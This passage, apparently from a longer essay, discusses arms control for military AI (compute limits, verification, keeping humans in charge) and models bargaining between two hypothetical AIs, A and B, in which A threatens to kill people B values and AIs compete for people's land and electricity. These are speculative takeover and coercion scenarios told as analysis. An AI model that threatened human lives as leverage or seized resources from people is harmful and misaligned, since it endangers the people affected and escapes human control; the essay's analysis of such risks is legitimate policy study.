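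In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz attribute the lack of verification for biological weapons to three things: private companies as well as governments do the research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. All three also apply to AI, and software is even easier to hide than bacteria.

The Biological Weapons Convention has helped make such weapons disreputable among states, which may be its main achievement. Two AIs could make a more reliable agreement if they let each other inspect their laboratories and code. Without inspections, a promise to give up pathogens would be little more reliable than that of the Soviet Union, which joined the Convention but kept producing anthrax at Sverdlovsk.

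### Arms control for military AI

Nuclear inspectors have been able to rely on physical measurements. Under one Cold War treaty, they measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no instrument can make a comparable check on an AI. Researchers cannot yet look inside a model and prove that it won't escalate a crisis, so two states that relied on AI advisers could sign a treaty in good faith and still be unable to guarantee that they would keep it.

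Their main proposal is to limit computing power, because inspectors can measure it. They suggest monitoring the computers that train and run military AI, using equipment that its owners can't tamper with. They expect computing power to predict danger better for military systems than for AI in general, but nobody has tested this. They also propose that experts from rival states work together before a crisis, and that states tell each other more about the systems they are building.

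Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should insist that its enemies keep humans in charge of their weapons. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass the report on, although procedure required him to. An automated system might have followed procedure and passed it on.

The same paper discusses objections to arms control in general. Openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and one critic argues that successful agreements can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. Political conditions are also unfavorable for now. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

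A register of every large computing site would help inspectors, but it would also give attackers a list of targets, putting people who live near data centres at risk. Registration would be safer if states first moved military computing out of cities.

These proposals bind states, so they would restrain an AI party only while it depended on government-controlled hardware. They would be most useful during that period, because limits on computing power could slow the race that gives AIs a reason to take people's land and electricity.

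### Could protection make war easier to accept?

In the earlier example, A doesn't care about people and B values them at 40 units. If A is equally likely to carry out its threat or back down, B would hand over up to 20 units to save them. If filters, masks and shelters would save nine people in ten, the threat endangers only 4 units' worth, and B would hand over at most 2. Deterring A by refusal also becomes easier. If killing people uses up 2 units of A's hardware, a 67% chance that B will refuse is enough to deter A, compared with 95% before.

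But B would also have less reason to avoid war. A war that killed everyone would leave B with an expected 40 − 40 = 0 units. With protection it expects 40 − 4 = 36, so it can refuse a bad settlement. If the two AIs settle halfway between their limits, B now gets 48 units instead of 30. The bargaining range shrinks from 60 units to 24, so a smaller misjudgement can start a war. The two could previously settle even if each put its own chance of winning at 80%, but with protection that limit falls to 62%.

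The average number of deaths would still fall unless war became more than ten times as likely. That would be a very large increase, but nobody has measured how an AI that cares about people would act if they were safer. A measure that gave little protection but appeared to give more would be the most dangerous, because B might go to war believing that its people were safe.

A ban on using a weapon affects hostages differently from a ban on possessing it. An AI system that promises not to bomb cities but keeps its bombs can still threaten to break the promise. If it destroys its stock of a pathogen and its rival can verify this, it can't threaten people with that pathogen until it makes more.

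| Measure | Effect on deaths in a war | Effect on people's value as hostages | Could it make war more acceptable to an AI that cares about them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air, early warning, masks and vaccines | Fewer from disease, but no fewer from bombs | Lower if the threat is a disease | Yes, if disease was its main fear |
| Refuges and food stores | Fewer, unless the stores and refuges become targets | Lower if they are scattered, perhaps higher if they are not | Yes |
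| Settlements off the Earth | Almost no change for people on Earth | Lower only for threats to wipe out the species | Yes, if it mainly cares about the species surviving |
| Storing people | Fewer, if revival works | Lower for hidden copies, higher for captured ones | Yes |
| Ban on attacking cities | Fewer while both sides obey | Little change | Yes, if it trusts the ban |
| Verified destruction of a weapon | Fewer from that weapon | Lower | Yes, but less if other weapons remain |
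| Limits on computing power or industry | Fewer from lost land, electricity and heat | Little change | Probably not much |

If B moved everyone it valued into shelters during a crisis, A might conclude that B was about to attack, and so strike first. Filters and food stores built years earlier would not suggest an imminent attack. B could reassure A further by also protecting the people on A's side, which an AI that valued everyone equally would want to do anyway.
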